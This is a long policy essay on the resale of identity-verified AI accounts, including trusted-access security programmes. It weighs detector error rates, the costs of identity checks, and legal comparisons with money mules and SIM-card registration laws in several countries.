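Trusted-access programmes make it easier to notice when someone other than the approved user is on an account. OpenAI wants members to reserve a workspace for internal security work, so other traffic there stands out. Anthropic requires data retention by default, so it can review past requests, and it knows which team each Red Team organisation named. Google's partners keep track of their own employees' use. These measures help most against an outsider who logs in from elsewhere, and less against a buyer who works through the seller's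 computer on similar tasks, whose activity might look much like the seller's.

When resale is rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. To use invented numbers, suppose a detector catches 90% of resold accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and a provider runs it on ordinary accounts and on a trusted-access programme.

| | Ordinary accounts | Trusted-access accounts |
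|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Resold | 1,000 | 200 |
| Resold accounts flagged (90%) | 900 | 180 |
| Other accounts flagged (1%) | 9,990 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 65% |

Among ordinary accounts, the detector flags about 11 honest customers for every resold account it flags. In the trusted programme, the same detector flags roughly one honest customer for every two resold accounts. The ratios differ only because 0.1% of ordinary accounts are resold, compared with 2% of accounts in the programme.

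The better result depends on the share of accounts that have been resold, not on the programme's small size. If only 10 of the 10,000 trusted accounts had been resold, the detector would flag 9 of them and about 100 others, so again only 8% of the flagged accounts would have been resold. Nobody knows the real share. Looser safeguards make a trusted account more valuable to a buyer, which should increase resale, but its holder has passed stricter vetting and has more to lose. Investigators haven't yet described a trusted account for sale.

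A provider could also make the detector more precise. For about 64% of its flags on ordinary accounts to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only one honest account in 2,000, instead of one in 100. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published error rates for this kind of detector, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to that rate.

With numbers like these, a flag on an ordinary account is a reason to investigate but a poor reason to ban the user. In a trusted programme, a flag may justify pausing the extra capabilities while a person reviews the account, though a mistaken pause does more harm there because the user may be a defender responding to an attack.

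The follow-up check has to be one that a seller would fail and an honest user would pass. A selfie doesn't work when the seller is cooperating, because both would pass it. Asking an employer to confirm that a particular job was real is more promising, though independent researchers have no employer to ask. Being able to ask an employer is another advantage of approving organisations.

### Who the checks shut out

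In October 2026, some Claude users with Russian passports complained that Anthropic had suspended their accounts right after they passed an identity check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), citing the news site Meduza, described a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic had taken the user's subscription payment two days before the suspension. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reportedly had similar experiences.

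Anthropic's published rules don't list Russian citizenship as grounds for suspension, and nobody has shown that nationality was the cause. One user shared an unauthenticated message saying that automated systems had found many signals of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. Anthropic had not publicly addressed the complaints when the article appeared on October 30.

Anthropic's help page lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban after verification, so that rule might have caught complainants who signed up in Russia and later emigrated. Some may have broken other rules. Anthropic's system may also treat a Russian document as a warning sign, because people in Russia do buy access they aren't supposed to have. Honest emigrants can look a lot like those buyers, so a detector would be prone to flagging them wrongly.

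Anthropic's general answer to worries about its ID checks is that they affect only a small subset of users with flagged accounts, as its spokesman said of the new privacy policy. The spokesman also sent TechCrunch (2026) a post by Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar, which adds that the change updated the appeals process. On this view, the ID check helps users who are wrongly flagged by giving them a way to keep their accounts.

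This reply is reasonable, but Anthropic wouldn't say how big the subset is. TechCrunch puts Claude's monthly users in the tens of millions, and if the subset were 1% of 30 million users, it would be 300,000 people. If the Russian complaints are accurate, some people also did what Anthropic asked and lost their accounts anyway. They can appeal through a form that works only while they are logged in to the banned account. That shouldn't stop a genuine user, but it is a problem for anyone whose merchant holds the password.

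Under OpenAI's approach to security keys, a member who can't or won't get one loses only the special access. A provider could treat suspected resale the same way, returning a flagged account to ordinary safeguards until it knows more. An honest user would keep ordinary access, while a resold trusted account would lose most of its value to the buyer. This would do less to prevent the resale of ordinary accounts, since those buyers often just want cheap access.

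Identity checks can also exclude people no one suspects of wrongdoing. Anthropic doesn't accept temporary paper IDs, which may be all someone has while waiting for a replacement document or an immigration decision. People without accepted documents face similar trouble under laws that require ID to buy a SIM card.

For its cyber programme, Anthropic also asks smaller testing firms for a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons Anthropic might refuse an organisation, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them where the organisation operates. That criterion addresses resale directly, but a competent, honest firm can be refused because of its location.

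Honest users who pass the checks also give up some privacy. Persona holds their ID and selfie images and may use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic says it can view the images when needed but doesn't copy them or train models on them. Outsourcing the checks shifts the risk of a leak to the vendor but doesn't remove it. *X-rated Compliance Theater* cites a 2025 breach at a vendor used by the chat service Discord, which exposed images of government IDs, and argues that easily bypassed checks may not justify the loss of privacy.

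Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allows the company to retain and review what businesses send to certain designated models, even if it had earlier agreed to keep nothing. A hospital's security team might reasonably hesitate to send details of its unpatched systems under those terms. But without such records, Anthropic would find it much harder to notice someone else using the team's account.

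## The account holder and the law on money mules

An indemnity means little to an account holder with no savings, but she could still lose her career or her freedom if convicted of a crime. Prosecutors have long dealt with a closely similar case, the money mule, who passes a bank's identity check and then lets a criminal use the account.

### How a mule account works

A fraudster needs a bank account to receive his victims' money, and one in his own name would lead the police to him, so he recruits a money mule. Some mules forward the money themselves and keep a cut, while others hand over the account. In China, the full set handed over consists of a bank card, its security token, an ID card and a SIM card, according to Xie (谢, 2026) in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪“主观明知”认定规则检视*, a study of how Chinese courts decide what account sellers knew.

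RUSI, a British security think tank, found that more than half of the money entering mule accounts leaves within an hour, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*. The account may be empty by the time the victim calls the police, but it is still in the mule's name.

The mule is often the only person in the chain whom prosecutors can easily reach. The US Justice Department describes mules as forwarding victims' money to fraudsters abroad. The mule may also deserve punishment in their own right, because the fraudster couldn't have collected the money without an account. A provider that checks passports can identify someone who sells an AI account just as easily. But the buyer may have needed the seller less, since he could perhaps have used another model.

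### What a mule has to know

Four countries that prosecute mules require different states of mind, from actual knowledge down to negligence.

| Offence | State of mind | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---:|
| US: money laundering | Knowledge that the money came from a crime, including wilful blindness | 20 years |
| UK: Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 | Knowledge or suspicion | 14 years |
| Singapore: rash money laundering | Some suspicion, without further enquiry | 5 years |
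| Singapore: negligent money laundering | Missing or ignoring warning signs that a reasonable person would notice | 3 years |
| Singapore: disclosing one's own Singpass login | Knowledge, or reasonable grounds to believe, that the purpose is to commit or help an offence | 3 years |
| China: aiding information-network crime | Knowledge that someone is using a network to commit a crime | 3 years |

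Under the main US money-laundering statute, the defendant must know that the money came from a serious crime, though not which one. Prosecutors usually also have to prove that the defendant meant to promote the crime or knew that the transaction was designed to disguise the money. Wilful blindness counts as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the Supreme Court defined it as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A mule could meet this test if he thinks his online employer is probably a fraudster and refuses to look the company up for that reason. Foolishly failing to wonder about the employer isn't enough.

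An FBI official quoted by The Examiner warned that acting as a money mule is illegal and punishable "even if you don't know you're committing a crime". The warning is right about a mule who doesn't know the law, but misleading about one who honestly believes the money is legitimate. The second mule may lose the account and have to repay victims, but isn't guilty of laundering under that statute.

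The UK requires only suspicion, which is a lower standard. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Da Silva* (2006) that suspicion means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist, and that vague unease isn't enough. So a mule who thinks the money is probably fine but could be stolen, and goes ahead, commits an offence if it was stolen.

Singapore lowered its standard for convicting money mules because prosecutors struggled to prove that a mule knew, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that the money was linked to crime. Regulation Tomorrow's *Singapore toughens laws to combat financial crime and money laundering* (2023) describes this as a significant difficulty. New offences took effect on February 8, 2024. According to the Singapore Police Force's *CDSA and CMA Bill Amendments*, a person launders money rashly by going ahead despite some suspicion and without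 making enquiries to settle it, and negligently by continuing despite red flags that an ordinary, reasonable person would notice. A mule who suspected nothing can therefore still go to prison. FinTech Global's *New AML Act reinforces Singapore’s global reputation* reports that, after a later change, prosecutors no longer have to prove a direct link between the money and a crime, and need only show that the accused knew or should have known that the money was illicit.

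Singapore also created offences for the misuse of Singpass, the national digital identity that people can use to open accounts and sign in to many services. Under the first, described in Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Offences to Prevent Singpass Abuse and Rash and Negligent Money Laundering*, users may not disclose their login details or let someone into their account if they know, or have reasonable grounds to believe, that the purpose is to commit or help an offence. A second offence covers people who obtain or supply other people's logins. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Legislative changes to provide for new money laundering offences* describes its exceptions for legitimate purposes, which don't protect a supplier who has reason to believe that the logins are likely to be used in a crime.

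The user offence is probably the closest existing model for a law against selling verified AI access. It applies as soon as a user hands over the login, even if no victim has lost money. It is narrower than the advice that accompanied it. "Our bank accounts and Singpass accounts are for our own use," said the government minister Josephine Teo (Mothership, 2023). A father who lets his daughter use his login to book his medical appointment ignores that advice, but he hasn't committed the offence, because he has no reason to expect a crime.

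### China's crackdown on card sellers

China has the most experience of prosecuting people simply for selling their accounts. Its aiding offence, added to the criminal law in 2015, covers anyone who provides technical support, payment services or other help while knowing that someone is using an information network to commit a crime, if the circumstances are serious. Prosecutors hardly used it at first. Xie counted 194 published judgments for 2019. In October 2020 the government began its "card-cutting" campaign against the trade in bank cards and SIM cards, and the count rose to 3,402 that year and 23,522 in 2021.

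Published judgments understate the number of people prosecuted for aiding cybercrime. Xie's database holds 12,551 judgments for all of 2022, but prosecutors charged 64,000 people in the first half of that year, according to Asia Business Daily's *China's Supreme People's Procuratorate Prosecuted Over 60,000 for Cybercrime Aiding*.

Xie argues that the campaign could produce so many convictions because the authorities had already made knowledge easier to prove. In 2019 the country's highest court and its prosecutors listed circumstances from which a court may infer knowledge, unless other evidence contradicts it. These include an abnormal price, continuing after a regulator's warning, and repeatedly using false identities to avoid investigation. Under later documents, courts were also to consider how many cards a defendant had sold. Under a 2021 document, trading in five bank cards, or 20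 SIM cards in other people's names, was serious enough to meet the offence's other requirement.

Some courts went beyond the list and treated the arrival of fraud money in an account as proof that its owner knew about the fraud. Xie describes a defendant called Chen who lent a bank card to a cousin's husband and received nothing for it. Seven fraud victims paid about 220,000 yuan into the account, and the court sentenced Chen to three months' detention. In another case, a mother got eight months in prison after opening a card at the request of her daughter, who was doing a friend a favour. A defendant called Xiong, who sold one bank card and one SIM card for 500 yuan (about $70), got 14 months after turning himself in. About 15.5 million yuan had passed through the account, and investigators tied about 500,000 of it to fraud. The court relied partly on a notice Xiong had signed at the bank,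 which warned customers not to sell their accounts.

Providers' terms of use resemble that notice, and a court that reasoned like the one in Xiong's case could treat a seller's acceptance of the terms as evidence that she knew about a crime.

It isn't clear how common this reasoning was. Of 18,504 judgments up to July 2023, Xie found only 146 in which the parties seriously disputed what the defendant knew and the court addressed the dispute. Xie judged that courts had stretched the list of circumstances in 98 of them, for example by relying on signed notices or on anti-fraud videos that defendants had watched, and had reasoned backwards from the money in another 34. Because these cases were contested, we can infer little from them about the thousands of defendants who admitted guilt. Xie also reports that local police forces had targets for this offence, which would have encouraged them to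 pursue the easiest suspects.

Outcomes for SIM sellers have varied widely. Two dealers who sold about 475 SIM cards and made 120,000 yuan committed the aiding offence, but prosecutors did not prosecute the students and others who had supplied the cards. A student who sold nine SIM cards for 450 yuan also avoided prosecution, but the telecoms regulator in Hebei province limited the student to one phone number and barred any new lines for two years. People who register a SIM card have duties separate from the duty not to help a criminal.

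A holder who does more than sell the card faces a heavier charge. Sang (桑, 2023) sets out the official guidance in *涉非典型“两卡”案如何实现罚当其罪*. Selling only the card can amount to aiding. A seller who then moves the money, or scans their own face so that someone else can move it, can be guilty of concealing the proceeds of crime if they know where the money came from. Someone who knows about the fraud and works steadily with the gang can be guilty of the fraud itself. The rule on face scans would matter for AI accounts, because a seller who takes another selfie when the provider asks for one gives the buyer new help, and by then she may know more about him.

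Critics argued that China had criminalised people who were barely involved, and the authorities partly agreed. Guidance in 2024 endorsed administrative penalties for minors, students and people whom gangs had tricked or coerced, when the authorities decline to prosecute or impose criminal punishment. New guidance in July 2025 advised courts to be cautious about finding that a defendant knew of the crime. China Daily's *Guideline targets cybercrime enablers* (2025) reports that it also allows harsher treatment of organisers who exploit minors, students or elderly people. In a guiding case, the Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026) told prosecutors handling minors who sold their own bank cards to focus on what the minors actually knew.

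China's Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2026) reported about 25,000 aiding cases against 38,000 people in 2025, 62% fewer cases than the year before.

Some scholars would narrow criminal liability further. Li (2026), in *Overcriminalization in Cybercrime Governance*, would require actual knowledge and use ordinary accomplice liability where investigators can identify the main crime. Xie would prosecute organised traders but leave one-off sellers to administrative penalties. Xie would also add a probation period for students, so that gangs can't treat them as risk-free recruits.

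### Warnings and fraud markers

US authorities do not prosecute most of the money mules they identify. A 2019 initiative stopped more than 600 mules and led to over 30 indictments, three times the previous year's number, SecurityWeek reported. In a later round, agencies acted against more than 3,000 mules but charged only a little over 20, or under 1%, according to CyberInsider's *U.S. Law Enforcement Cracks Down on Over 3000 Money Mules*. Most of the rest received warning letters. The Justice Department sent 4,670 of these letters in one round, CyberScoop reported.

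A warning letter protects a mule who has been deceived, and it makes a later prosecution easier because someone who carries on after receiving one can hardly claim ignorance. AI providers could send similar messages to holders whose accounts look resold, ideally describing the harm that buyers have caused. The replies could also give the provider useful information, for example that a holder had lent her account to a colleague.

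British banks rely heavily on fraud markers. Members of Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation, record suspected mules in a database that other members consult, and a marker can stay there for six years. A marked person may struggle to get a bank account or a loan. Cifas reports that members filed more than 22,000 cases in 2025 under a new category for mules. Members don't need a conviction to file a marker, which makes the process quick and cheap but leaves the marked person to get any mistake corrected.

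Having a bank account closed harms the holder far more than losing a Claude subscription harms most users. A marker shared between AI companies would be a stronger penalty than a ban by one provider, but false positives would also do more damage, since one might lock an honest security tester out of every leading model at once.

### Who gets punished, and whether it deters others

Mules are mostly young. In China, more than 80% of defendants in aiding cases are under 35 and a third are under 25, according to China Daily. In Britain, people under 30 accounted for 57% of mule cases in the first half of 2026, and people under 21 for 17%, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*. Many are inexperienced or short of money. The outlet Huanqiu (环球网) describes a 17-year-old vocational student in Chongqing, raised by a single father, who lent his payment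 accounts and bank card to criminals. Prosecutors supervised him, arranged counselling and career training, and dropped the case in December 2025.

Recruiters don't always get longer sentences than the people they recruit. In a Shanghai case that China Daily describes, a student called Gao persuaded two others to rent him three bank cards, which he used in a scam that made 570,000 yuan. He received a suspended sentence of eight months. His recruits were treated leniently, which seems fair, but Xiong got a longer sentence for a single card than Gao did for his whole scheme. Different courts decided the two cases, and the guidance changed between them.

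There seems to be no good study of whether punishing mules deters other people. Case numbers are a poor substitute because they also depend on how hard the authorities look for mules. British mule filings rose 69% in the year to the first half of 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes some of the rise to better detection and a new filing category.

China's figures give some reason to doubt that mass prosecution of card sellers was holding back fraud. Aiding cases fell by 62%, yet courts concluded only 1.2% more telecom and online fraud cases in 2025. Prosecutors don't seem to have simply charged the card sellers with concealing criminal proceeds instead, since those cases fell by 18%. But fraud cases take time to reach court, and one year is a short test. The Supreme People's Court sees the fall in aiding cases as a sign that cooperation between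 agencies is working, but the July 2025 guidance may explain much of it.

The law also deters people only if they know they are breaking it. Cifas found that 22% of British adults thought muling was legal, according to the FF News press release *New Research Reveals 65% of UK Money Mules Are Under 30*. The law on selling AI accounts is probably even less widely known, since no country has a well-known offence of selling one.

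### How far the comparison holds

One objection to comparing AI account sellers with money mules is that a mule handles the proceeds of a crime that has already happened, whereas an account seller supplies a tool before any crime takes place.

This is true of mules who forward money but much less true of those who sell the account. In *R v GH* (2015), a man opened bank accounts for a fraudster before any victim had paid for the non-existent car insurance the fraudster went on to sell. The UK Supreme Court held that the man could still be guilty, because the payments were criminal property by the time his arrangement affected them. China's card sellers also usually hand over the card before the fraud money arrives.

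A bigger difference is in the warning signs. A mule who keeps control of the account sees strangers' money come in and gets instructions to send it elsewhere. An AI account seller sees nothing after the sale, so she has to judge the buyer from the offer. An offer to buy a bank account is suspicious in itself, because most people can open their own for little or nothing. Many people buy AI accounts for less sinister reasons, such as to get a lower price or because the provider doesn't sell where they live. A court that inferred from a strange buyer and an odd price that the seller knew about a crime would be wrong much more often about AI accounts than about bank accounts.

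Trusted-access accounts are closer to bank accounts in this respect. A genuine security tester can apply in his own name, so someone who pays a stranger for looser safeguards probably couldn't pass the vetting or doesn't want OpenAI to know who he is. The buyer might still be harmless, since vetting also turns away some honest testers. But the seller works in security and knows what the tool can do, so it is easier to argue that she saw the risk.

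Money-laundering offences also require criminal property, meaning the proceeds of crime, but the hospital's attacker bought computing and advice. Prosecutors can't use those offences against the tester merely because her login helped him, so the different mental standards are useful here mainly as models for a new law.

### The four account holders under each standard

If a country made it a crime to give a stranger verified access, and applied one of these mental standards to the buyer's plans, the outcome of a case would depend a good deal on what kind of account holder was on trial.

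The security tester in the hospital case is a knowing seller. If she sold to a buyer who wouldn't give his name and didn't explain why he needed her account, US prosecutors would have to show that she thought a crime was highly probable and avoided finding out. Her messages might prove that, but a short exchange about price wouldn't. The UK standard is suspicion, which would cover her if she saw a real possibility of crime. Almost any seller who thought about it would see one, so the standard is very broad when most buyers are harmless. Singapore's Singpass wording would cover her if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the buyer planned an offence, and a court could easily decide that a professional tester had such grounds.

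A **recruited holder**, such as a villager paid to hold up an ID card for a selfie, would probably be innocent under the US and UK standards if they had no idea what Claude is. A negligence standard is riskier for the villager, because courts would have to decide whether the reasonable person has the villager's knowledge or that of someone who uses AI at work. Chinese guidance, as written, handles this better by directing courts to weigh a defendant's understanding, experience and living conditions. Recruits who return for several checks, or persuade their neighbours to take part, would have a weaker defence.

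The **sharer** should be safe under all of these standards, because the consultant who lends her login to a teammate knows who he is and what he wants. But Chen was convicted for helping a relative, and a court that reasoned backwards from the harm could also hold the consultant responsible if her teammate turned out to be a thief.

A theft victim hasn't given anyone access, so none of these offences should apply. Phishing is harder because the victim does disclose the password, by typing it into a fake page. Under Singapore's wording, such a victim isn't guilty because they have no reason to believe that the page's purpose is criminal, but they would be guilty under a strict-liability offence.

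### Offences that could already reach a seller

Without a new law, prosecutors could still charge some sellers.

Aiding a crime is the most obvious charge. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that an accomplice must intend to help the crime and know about it in advance. The tester would be guilty if the buyer had told her about the hospital and she sold the login to help him attack it, but not if she had only a general feeling that he planned to do something wrong. UK law has a separate offence of assisting a crime while believing that someone will commit it, which applies even if the crime never happens.

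Computer-misuse law may fit better. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years, to supply an "article", which includes electronic data, believing that it is likely to be used in hacking. A login is arguably such an article. The offence requires more than suspicion but less than knowledge of the plan, so it suits the tester's case rather well.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans trafficking in passwords that let people into a computer without authorisation, but only if the seller intends to defraud. A prosecutor could argue that the tester meant to cheat OpenAI out of its control over who used the programme. An appeals court gave some support to part of this argument in *United States v. Nosal* (2016), when it held that an employee couldn't authorise former colleagues to use her login after the company had revoked their access. It is much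 less certain that the sale itself amounts to fraud, because the tester told the truth when she applied, unlike a merchant's recruit who opens an account to hand it over and promises the provider not to.

China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud goes further, banning people from illegally selling, renting or lending internet accounts, phone cards and bank accounts, and from helping others pass real-name checks. Police can fine sellers up to ten times what they earned and, in serious cases, detain them for up to 15 days. They don't have to prove that the seller knew about a particular crime. Someone paid to pass a Claude identity check for another person could fall under that wording, although the ban mainly concerns accounts with Chinese services, and the law may not apply to someone in Indonesia or Tajikistan.

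The hospital's claim against the tester would be harder than a fraud victim's claim against a mule. A fraud victim can often demand the money back because it went into the mule's account, whatever the mule knew. The tester received $300 from the buyer and nothing from the hospital. To recover its $2 million, the hospital would have to prove that she knowingly gave the attacker substantial help, or that she owed the hospital a duty of care and breached it. Courts hesitate to hold people liable for strangers' crimes unless those crimes were foreseeable. Her knowledge of what the tool could do would again be the hospital's best evidence.

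## What SIM-card registration shows about registrants, dealers and operators

The hardest part of a criminal case against the tester would be proving what she knew about her buyer, and governments have had the same trouble with phone numbers. A SIM card is the chip, or in newer phones the downloaded file, that connects a phone to a number on an operator's network. Most countries now require operators to record a customer's identity before activating a card. A customer can register a card honestly and then give it to a stranger, who uses it to call victims from a number in the customer's name.

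Registering a SIM card for a stranger resembles the resale of verified AI access more closely than money muling does, because the stranger uses a service and the registered customer does not see what he does with it. The practice has also gone on long enough for governments to try several remedies, from jailing subscribers to fining operators, and for criminals to adapt.

### Singapore's separate offences

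Teo (2024) told Singapore's parliament in *Second Reading of the Law Enforcement and Other Matters Bill* that criminals used more than 23,000 local phone lines for scams and other cybercrime in 2023, four times as many as in 2021. In a sample of local SIM cards misused for crime, close to 80% were registered with another person's details.

Under the old law, police had to prove that a subscriber knew why the buyer wanted the card. Teo described a man who signed up for 11 lines and sold them to a friend, who supposedly needed them to open accounts on cryptocurrency platforms. Six of the lines were later linked to scam cases. The man said he had known nothing, and the police dropped the matter because they had no evidence that he had. A middleman who bought more than 1,000 fraudulently registered cards over about a decade was not convicted either.

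The new law has separate offences for the subscriber, the middleman and the retailer. This table simplifies the text of the Parliament of Singapore's *Law Enforcement and Other Matters Bill* (2024).

| Accused | Conduct | State of mind required | What puts the burden on the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | Hands over a SIM registered with their own details | Knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that it is for a crime | Acting for gain, or not taking reasonable steps to learn who and where the recipient is, or what the card is for |
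| Middleman who supplies cards | Supplies a SIM registered with someone else's details, or an unregistered one | The same | The same facts (for registered cards), dealing in more than 10 cards, or supplying one already used in a crime |
| Anyone who trades cards for payment | Buys, sells or rents a SIM registered with someone else's details | None | The trade itself, unless the accused proves a defence |
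| Retailer | Registers a SIM with a person's details | Knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that the person did not agree or the details are false | Nothing |

A first offence carries a fine of up to S$10,000 (roughly US$8,000), up to three years in prison, or both. People who let someone else use their personal details to register a card commit a separate offence.

The third column resembles Singapore's rule on Singpass logins, but the fourth matters more in practice. A subscriber who took money is presumed guilty on the point that police used to find hardest to establish, and she has to prove that she had no reasonable grounds to expect a crime. Teo described this as a duty to prove that she was unaware, but the Bill is stricter, because a subscriber who honestly suspected nothing is still guilty if she had good reason to suspect.

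Retailers face an even stricter rule on one point. If a shop registers a SIM card in someone's name when it should realise that person has not agreed, and anyone later uses the card in a crime, the shop is guilty even if it could not have foreseen the crime.

The government did not want to punish a daughter who registers a phone for her elderly father. The presumptions mostly don't apply to her, because she gains nothing and knows who will use the phone and why.

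If a country copied the subscriber offence for verified AI accounts, a court would presume that the security tester had grounds to expect a crime, because she took $300 and may have asked the buyer nothing. It would presume the same of the villager who was paid for a selfie, since payment alone is enough, but not of the consultant who lent her login to a teammate for free. The villager's ignorance of AI would help him rebut the presumption, but he would have to do so in court, perhaps without a good lawyer.

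A startup founder who sold leftover credits would also have to prove innocence. A stranger's offer of money for a SIM or bank account is a strong warning sign, but an offer for AI access is a much weaker one, so the same presumption of guilt would be wrong far more often.

The ban on trading SIM cards for payment avoids this problem because a buyer who proves a lawful purpose has a defence. In one worked example from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (MHA), a seller advertises registered cards online and a buyer takes five in other people's names, and both may be guilty. Under a similar rule for AI accounts, a student who proved they had bought one to write essays would have a defence.

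### Who the police have charged

The SIM offences came into force on January 1, 2025 (MHA, *Commencement of the Law Enforcement and Other Matters Act*). Within weeks, police were charging three men who had allegedly supplied 10 to 30 cards for cash or online gambling credit (Singapore Police Force, *Trio To Be Charged For Suspected Involvement In Fraudulently Registering Sim Cards*, 2025).

Many of the subscribers charged since then are very young and earn little. Singapore Police Force's *12 Persons To Be Charged For Their Suspected Involvement* (2025) concerns 12 people aged 15 to 20 who allegedly handed over 17 to 42 cards each for S$10 to S$15 a card, so none could have made more than S$630. The losses from a single card can be far larger. Tan's *Youth admits to recruiting others to buy SIM cards* reports on a 19-year-old recruiter who pleaded guilty after one of his cards was used in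 a scam that cost $290,850. He had found subscribers through Telegram groups and left the cards in hiding places for two men whose real identities he never learned.

In April 2026 a court sentenced a 26-year-old middleman linked to 574 SIM cards in the names of 22 people, an average of 26 each. Mothership's *S'porean man, 26, helped register 574 SIM cards for syndicate* (2026) reports that scammers used his cards to take S$139,500 from victims. His lawyer said he knew the cards were for something unlawful but not exactly what. The prosecutor called that irrelevant, and the Bill supports this view because it requires only grounds to expect some crime. He got four years, but the sentence also covered a knife attack, so it is a poor guide to the usual penalty for dealing in SIMs.

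Singapore has since increased the penalties. From December 30, 2025, people who supply SIMs to scammers may face up to 12 strokes of the cane and cannot take out new mobile lines, according to MDDI (2026), the country's digital ministry. But its High Court has been more lenient with young offenders. *Jail or reformative training not default sentence for young money mules* (Lum, 2026) reports that three judges rejected a guideline under which young offenders in scam cases would usually be locked up, calling it "too blunt", and replaced four offenders' detention with probation. These cases involved bank accounts and Singpass logins, but the court's reasoning would apply equally to a 15-year-old who sold SIM cards.

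### Dishonest shops and willing subscribers

Before 2025, many of the SIM cards used in scams came from shops. In Teo's sample of about 1,400 cards used in scams in the second half of 2023, nine retailers had sold about 65%. Shop staff could register an extra card while holding a customer's ID. The Singapore Police Force (2022) said five retailers and assistants had allegedly registered more than 460 prepaid cards by misusing other people's details.

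Teo argued that dishonest retailers might only lose their contracts with operators. This slightly understated the penalties under the old law, because police charged those five with computer misuse and illegally obtaining personal information. Singapore's privacy regulator also fined a shop owner S$48,000 in January 2024. Malay Mail's *Record S$48,000 fine for Singapore mobile phone retailer who misused customer data* (2024) reports that he had sold more than 1,000 such cards to anonymous buyers over four years. But neither the charges nor the fine punished a retailer for the scams that followed.

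Shops are still involved in the trade. AsiaOne's *Man to be charged over alleged fraudulent SIM card registrations* (2026) describes a 26-year-old accused of registering extra lines in his customers' names and passing them to others, who used them in impersonation scams. But most recent police announcements are about real subscribers who buy cards in bulk from several shops and hand them to a courier. The Singapore Police Force (2026) reported arresting 45 people over two weeks of March 2026 in an operation against such subscribers.

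This may partly reflect whom the police chose to pursue once they had a suitable offence. But we should also expect it if better checks at the counter make stolen identities harder to use, because syndicates then pay people to register in their own names. The reports of merchants hiring people to pass Claude's checks fit the same pattern.

### Limits on cards per person

Singapore used to let a person register 10 postpaid SIM cards with each operator. Since February 28, 2026, the limit has been 10 across all operators, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore tightens postpaid SIM card limit to 10 per person* (2026).

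The number of cards per subscriber seems to have fallen. Subscribers arrested in October 2025 had each handed over 38 to 66 cards, according to the Singapore Police Force (2025). AsiaOne's *20 people arrested, 42 under probe for fraudulently registering SIM cards* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 33 for an operation in August 2026. Some of the August group may have registered their cards before the new limit took effect, and anyone who supplied 33 must have done so or found a way around it.

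If the limit had made cards scarce, syndicates should be paying more for them. The Singapore Police Force (2026) reported offers of up to S$30 a card in July, but by September the price in AsiaOne's *8 individuals to be charged for providing fraudulently registered SIM cards* (2026) was S$10 to S$15, the same as a year earlier. These few prices come only from people who got caught, but they don't suggest a shortage. Syndicates can apparently get around the limit by recruiting more people, such as five teenagers to supply the 50 cards that one used to.

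People can also get around the limit by registering cards through companies. Singapore Police Force's *Woman To Be Charged For Her Suspected Involvement* (2025) describes a 26-year-old who allegedly got more than 500 cards through a friend's company and more than 600 through a shell company, and sold them for S$20 to S$25 each. This was before the limit changed, but the new limit would not have stopped her because, according to the operator MyRepublic, it excludes business lines and data-only cards.

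Malaysia's limits are looser for people willing to use several operators. According to RinggitPlus' *New SIM Registration Rules Target Fraud-Linked Numbers*, citizens and permanent residents can have five cards per operator, and everyone else can have two. The rules also require biometric checks at registration, which should stop a shop from using a customer's details without her knowledge but won't stop a customer who wants to sell her SIM cards. Operators must also notify users of their registration status within 12 hours, according to Scoop's *New MCMC rules mandate biometric checks and SIM limits to fight fraud* (2026), which gives an honest person an early chance to object.

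### Making operators and dealers pay

Nigeria held operators responsible for improperly registered lines. In October 2015 its telecoms regulator fined MTN, the country's largest operator, 1.04 trillion naira, then about $5.2 billion, for missing a deadline to disconnect them. The regulations set a penalty of 200,000 naira per line, and the regulator counted about 5.2 million lines. It didn't have to show that anyone had used any of them in a crime. After negotiations, MTN settled in June 2016 for 330 billion naira, about $1.7 billion.

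A fine like this is easy to enforce because a missing name or fingerprint is visible in the operator's own records. For the same reason, it does nothing about a subscriber who registers with her real name and fingerprints and then sells the card, since that card would have counted as properly registered.

India concentrates on dealers, though it also limits most people to nine SIMs, or six in Assam, Jammu and Kashmir and the north-eastern states. Since December 2023, operators have had to register every dealer who sells for them, and face a penalty of 1 million rupees (about $12,000) for each one they fail to register. A dealer caught in fraud goes on a blacklist for three years. When the government announced the scheme, it said it had already blacklisted 67,000 dealers and cut off 5.2 million connections.

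Judging by those numbers, the problem seems much more spread out in India than in Singapore, where removing nine shops might have dealt with most of the bad cards in the sample. India also now requires a business that buys lines for its staff to have each user identified, as well as the business itself. That rule would have made things harder for the Singaporean with the shell company.

Hong Kong did less to police what happens after registration. Buyers of prepaid cards have had to register since March 2022, and operators cut off older unregistered cards in February 2023. One person may register up to 10 prepaid cards with each operator. Sellers were soon offering cards that someone else had already registered.

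### Whether registration reduced crime

The best reason for doubt comes from Mexico, which has introduced registration three times. It created a national register in 2009 and repealed it about three years later, after an official assessment found that it hadn't helped prevent or prosecute the crimes it targeted, chiefly extortion and kidnapping. Mexican newspapers had meanwhile reported that data from the register was for sale. In 2021 Congress approved a new register that included biometric data, and the Supreme Court struck it down in April 2022 as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy. A third scheme, without a biometric register, began in January 2026 and gave existing customers until the end of June to link their lines to their identity.

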